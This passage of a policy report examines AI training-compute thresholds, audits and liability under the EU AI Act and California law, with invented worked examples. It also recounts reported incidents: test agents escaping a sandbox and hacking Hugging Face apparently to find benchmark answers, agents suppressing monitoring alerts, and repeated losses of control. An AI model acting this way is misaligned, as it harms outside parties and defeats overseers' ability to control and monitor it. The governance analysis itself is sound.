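The deployable mechanisms can show that a company had the chips and used them heavily. Showing which model the chips were running, without taking the company's records on trust, mostly requires mechanisms from the third row.

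Time is a bigger obstacle to secure counters than chip area. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, using about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. But Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment, so regulators could be waiting until the early 2030s. The secure reports Ansari describes for NVIDIA's chips didn't support jobs spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

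Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known facilities. They divide enforcing an AI treaty into controlling declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and judge the first two tractable with today's concentrated chip industry. But they count on being able to shut a facility down if monitoring leaves doubts. A shutdown would stop a forbidden run but wouldn't help a regulator decide whether a permitted run used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with Ansari's more cautious view of measurement.

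Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, but its survey of large data centres had located only 15% of them. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and a site with 1,000 could do so in less than ten months.

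Verification gets harder as the compute threshold falls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²² FLOP. They think inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to chips. They would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would also have to find unmonitored groups of just over 16 chips, which are far too small for satellites to detect.

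## Who answers for the figure and for the model

Suppose an auditor confirms that a model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that released it has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The auditor hasn't shown that the model harmed anyone or that the company did anything wrong. If the total had been 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have had fewer duties, but the model would probably have been about as dangerous.

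A compute figure doesn't determine who is liable for harm either. The European Commission states that its guidelines on these duties don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. A hospital that lost data in an AI-assisted attack would have to show under some other law who was at fault, and the number of operations used to train the model would be of little help.

Ansari considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but insufficient for governing what happens after training. None of the EU, US and UK threshold rules he compares attaches any duty to inference, which is when a model acts.

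### The three uses compared

The last column of this table follows the EU's rules.

| | Prediction | Audit | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the figure | The developer's planners or an outside analyst | Someone independent of the developer | The company that places the model on the market |
| When | Before the run, or later without its records | During or after the run | Within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will |
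| Evidence | A design or published facts, often with a guess at utilisation | Logs, bills, power records, repeated training | The company's own best estimate, with its method |
| Tolerated error | Depends on the decision; a factor of three for Epoch AI's best label | No legal standard; about 20% is realistic with measured inputs | 30% of the reported figure |
| Consequence of a bad figure | Wasted money or a late model; for an analyst, a correction | The developer has to explain the gap | A possible fine |

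### One model under the EU rules

Take an invented company, Firm A, that plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The plan then grows:

| Date | Event | Total | Firm A's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Firm A makes its first estimate | 8.0 × 10²⁴ (forecast) | Keep monitoring |
| 1 May | Pretraining ends, after 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Keep monitoring |
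| 10 May | Managers approve reinforcement learning and private synthetic data worth 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (forecast) | Notify the Commission by 24 May |
| 15 July | Engineers measure the finished run | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Meet the systemic-risk duties |

The two weeks start when the managers make their decision, because Firm A then knows it will cross the threshold. If it waited for the July measurement, it would be more than seven weeks late.

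The final total is 37.5% above the January estimate, outside the Commission's 30% margin. But the estimate was right for the plan Firm A had in January, so the firm did nothing wrong by making it. It would be at fault if it had changed the plan without updating the estimate.

Firm B then licenses the model and trains it further. A third of the original compute is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Firm B uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP, it stays well below that and doesn't have to notify the Commission. If it uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $7.7 million at the H100 price used above, it becomes the provider of the modified model and must send its own notification. Firm A remains responsible for the original model, and Firm B is responsible for its changes.

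Whether Firm B has to notify depends on what Firm A discloses about its compute total, which only Firm A knows. Suppose Firm A had reported 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the error the Commission allows. A third of that is 4.3 × 10²⁴, so Firm B would conclude that its 4 × 10²⁴ was too little to make it a provider. If Firm A kept its total secret and Firm B couldn't estimate it, Firm B would have to use the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same 4 × 10²⁴ would be above it.

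Each company is responsible to the Commission for the figure it submits. A cloud provider that gave Firm A the wrong number of chip-hours doesn't have to notify the Commission, although Firm A might have a claim against the provider under their contract.

Responsibility for harm is less clear. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model. Suppose Firm B did this with its 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 5% of the original compute, and a criminal then used the model to break into a company. Firm B would have made the change that enabled the break-in without becoming a provider. According to legal research that Ansari cites, the AI Act leaves responsibility for this kind of harm largely unresolved.

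### Penalties and public disclosure

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, including by giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The requirement of intent or negligence should protect a company like Firm B that relied on someone else's figure in good faith.

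California's penalties are much smaller than the EU's. Under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, a large developer faces up to $1 million per violation if it makes materially false statements about its compliance, fails to report an incident or doesn't publish the required documents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. Only California's attorney general can seek the state's penalty, so a company harmed by another's false statement can't sue under this part of the law.

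The main duties that National Law Review lists don't include telling the state how many operations a model took. A developer that wrongly calculated 9 × 10²⁵ operations for its only large model would think the law didn't apply to it and file nothing. The state might never learn of the mistake unless an employee reported it or officials had some other reason to investigate.

The public sees little of this in either place. In the EU, a provider must publish a summary of its training data. It gives its other documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Codes of practice set out specific measures for meeting these duties but don't change who is entitled to the documents.

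In California, developers publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. Members of the public can also report possible incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the office of the Governor of California (2025). But the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Residents can therefore read how a company plans to handle incidents but have no right to see the incident reports.

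### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

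It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report this under SB 53. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which National Law Review describes in roughly these terms:

| Type of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control, that leads to death or injury | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No |
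| A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls | Arguable |

Breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The third type better fits a later episode in which OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold so that the law covers more incidents like the July attack.

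A second doubt is whether the models involved exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has said that the attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) points out that the company hasn't fully identified the models. OpenAI hasn't published their training compute either. Anthropic's experience suggests that a capable model can now be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the research model could be above or below the threshold, though the damage to Hugging Face would be the same.

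EU law has a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, and this model might be one of them. But according to an analysis Ansari cites, the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. Even if the model was covered, the operations the agents used to attack Hugging Face would not appear in the figure OpenAI reports to the Commission, because the attack took place during an evaluation, and evaluations don't count toward a model's training compute.

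A stricter law might not have helped. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, note that the bill covered only mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The July attack would have met neither condition.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

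California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He didn't need to show that any model had crossed a compute threshold, because he relied on two older and more general areas of law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes his claims:

- **Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
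- **Public nuisance.** He argues that unsafe testing endangers a large number of people and that the possible harm outweighs its social value.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack. Another allegation is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent escaped during a training run, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours.

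According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks. Bonta's office learned the larger number during its investigation, for which it had subpoenaed OpenAI.

Bonta asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. For 80 violations and the two named defendants, that is only $400,000, although a court might count violations differently. His other demands matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

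OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other developers is relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

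A lawsuit can deal with conduct that the people who set a compute threshold never considered, and a court can look at what the company knew and did. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong. Stein and Harris expected liability cases against AI companies to take anywhere from a few years to a decade or more. In the meantime, developers would have little guidance on how much security a test environment needs.

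### California's November 2026 report

Two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new legislation. Newsom had ordered them in September and asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts.

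The agency wants the state to set minimum safety standards, which developers now largely set for themselves. It is unclear how many companies the standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to standards for all AI companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plan, describes them as binding on every large frontier company. If lawmakers limit the standards to large frontier companies and keep SB 53's definitions, the 10²⁶-operation threshold will still determine who has to comply.

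In 2025, an earlier group of experts advised California to classify models by risk evaluations and by their effects once in use, as well as by size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models.

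The state would license the organisations that audit developers, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. SB 813, a law that takes effect in January 2027, sets up a framework for such organisations. A California State Senate press release describes that framework as voluntary, but the new version would be mandatory. Wiblin adds that developers would have to prove they comply, and that a court could stop further development of a model until they did.

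The agency also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies. Assigned auditors would be freer to question a compute figure, since the company couldn't replace them for doing so.

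Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. If the law also covered the model, the July attack would then have to be reported, with no need to argue about deception. The usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. But the current deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a shorter one wouldn't help if the developer missed the signs, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did.

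Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The purpose is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

### Measuring automated research

In some ways the new figure would be easier to calculate than training compute. If the state measured the share in chip-hours, a developer wouldn't need to know a parameter count, a peak rate or a utilisation. It would need records of which jobs ran on which chips. Large developers normally keep these records, and an auditor with full access could check them.

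The harder problem is deciding what to count. Imagine a developer with 100,000 H100s. It uses 20,000 to run AI research agents, 50,000 to train models and 30,000 to serve customers. The agents planned and launched the work on 30,000 of the training chips. If utilisation is 40% in training and 5% elsewhere, the share of automated research is:

| What counts as automated research | Share of chip-hours | Share of operations |
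|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 20% | 4% |
| Running the agents and the experiments they launch | 50% | 58% |

With a cap of 10%, this developer could be well within the limit or almost six times over it. Lawmakers would have to choose a unit and say whether an agent's experiments count. Wiblin also says the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling it. Coding assistants would be hard to classify. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and presumably some of that code serves research and some runs ordinary products.

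A cap on the agents' share of chip-hours also leaves their total unlimited. If the developer bought another 100,000 chips to serve customers, the share in the table's first row would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the agents used as many chip-hours as before. A month of intense automated research between two quiet ones could also be missed in a quarterly average. The state could fix both problems by limiting total chip-hours and requiring monthly figures.

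Even a well-defined cap would weaken over time, because better agents can do more research with the same compute. The state would have to lower the cap regularly or combine it with some measure of how much the agents achieve. OpenAI proposed in June that a national body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should measure recursive self-improvement, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains in a commentary on the proposal.

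These problems are more serious for a cap than for disclosure. If a developer used the same definition every quarter, officials could see whether automated research was growing quickly, even if they disputed the exact share. They would also have data to help them decide where to set a cap.

A waiting period would not require a compute figure. Amodei has proposed that Congress bar a new model, for 60 to 90 days, from helping to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a newly trained model this way, if the model advances the frontier. An auditor could check the dates in the company's logs. But Anthropic exempts safety research, so the auditor would still have to judge whether a job was safety research.

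### For and against the California plan

Wiblin mainly argues that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027, and that California can pass rules sooner than Congress, where supporters would need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Companies couldn't easily escape the rules by moving, because they couldn't relocate all their researchers within months and the law could apply to any company that does business in the state. The case for an early cap depends more on his uncertain date than the case for incident reports does.

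Some critics worry about giving officials this much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's similar federal proposal because Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Like Sacks, he thinks such rules would favour the largest companies. Licensed auditors and court review would provide some check on California's officials, but an immediate shutdown order would take effect before a court could examine it.

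Companies could also challenge the law itself. Wiblin expects them to argue that compulsory disclosure violates free speech, that California is regulating activity outside its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process. He also accepts that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major developer in depth.

The plan might not take effect soon enough for Wiblin's purpose. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective at once with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by simple majority in a special session and wait about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he didn't mention the cap on automated research.
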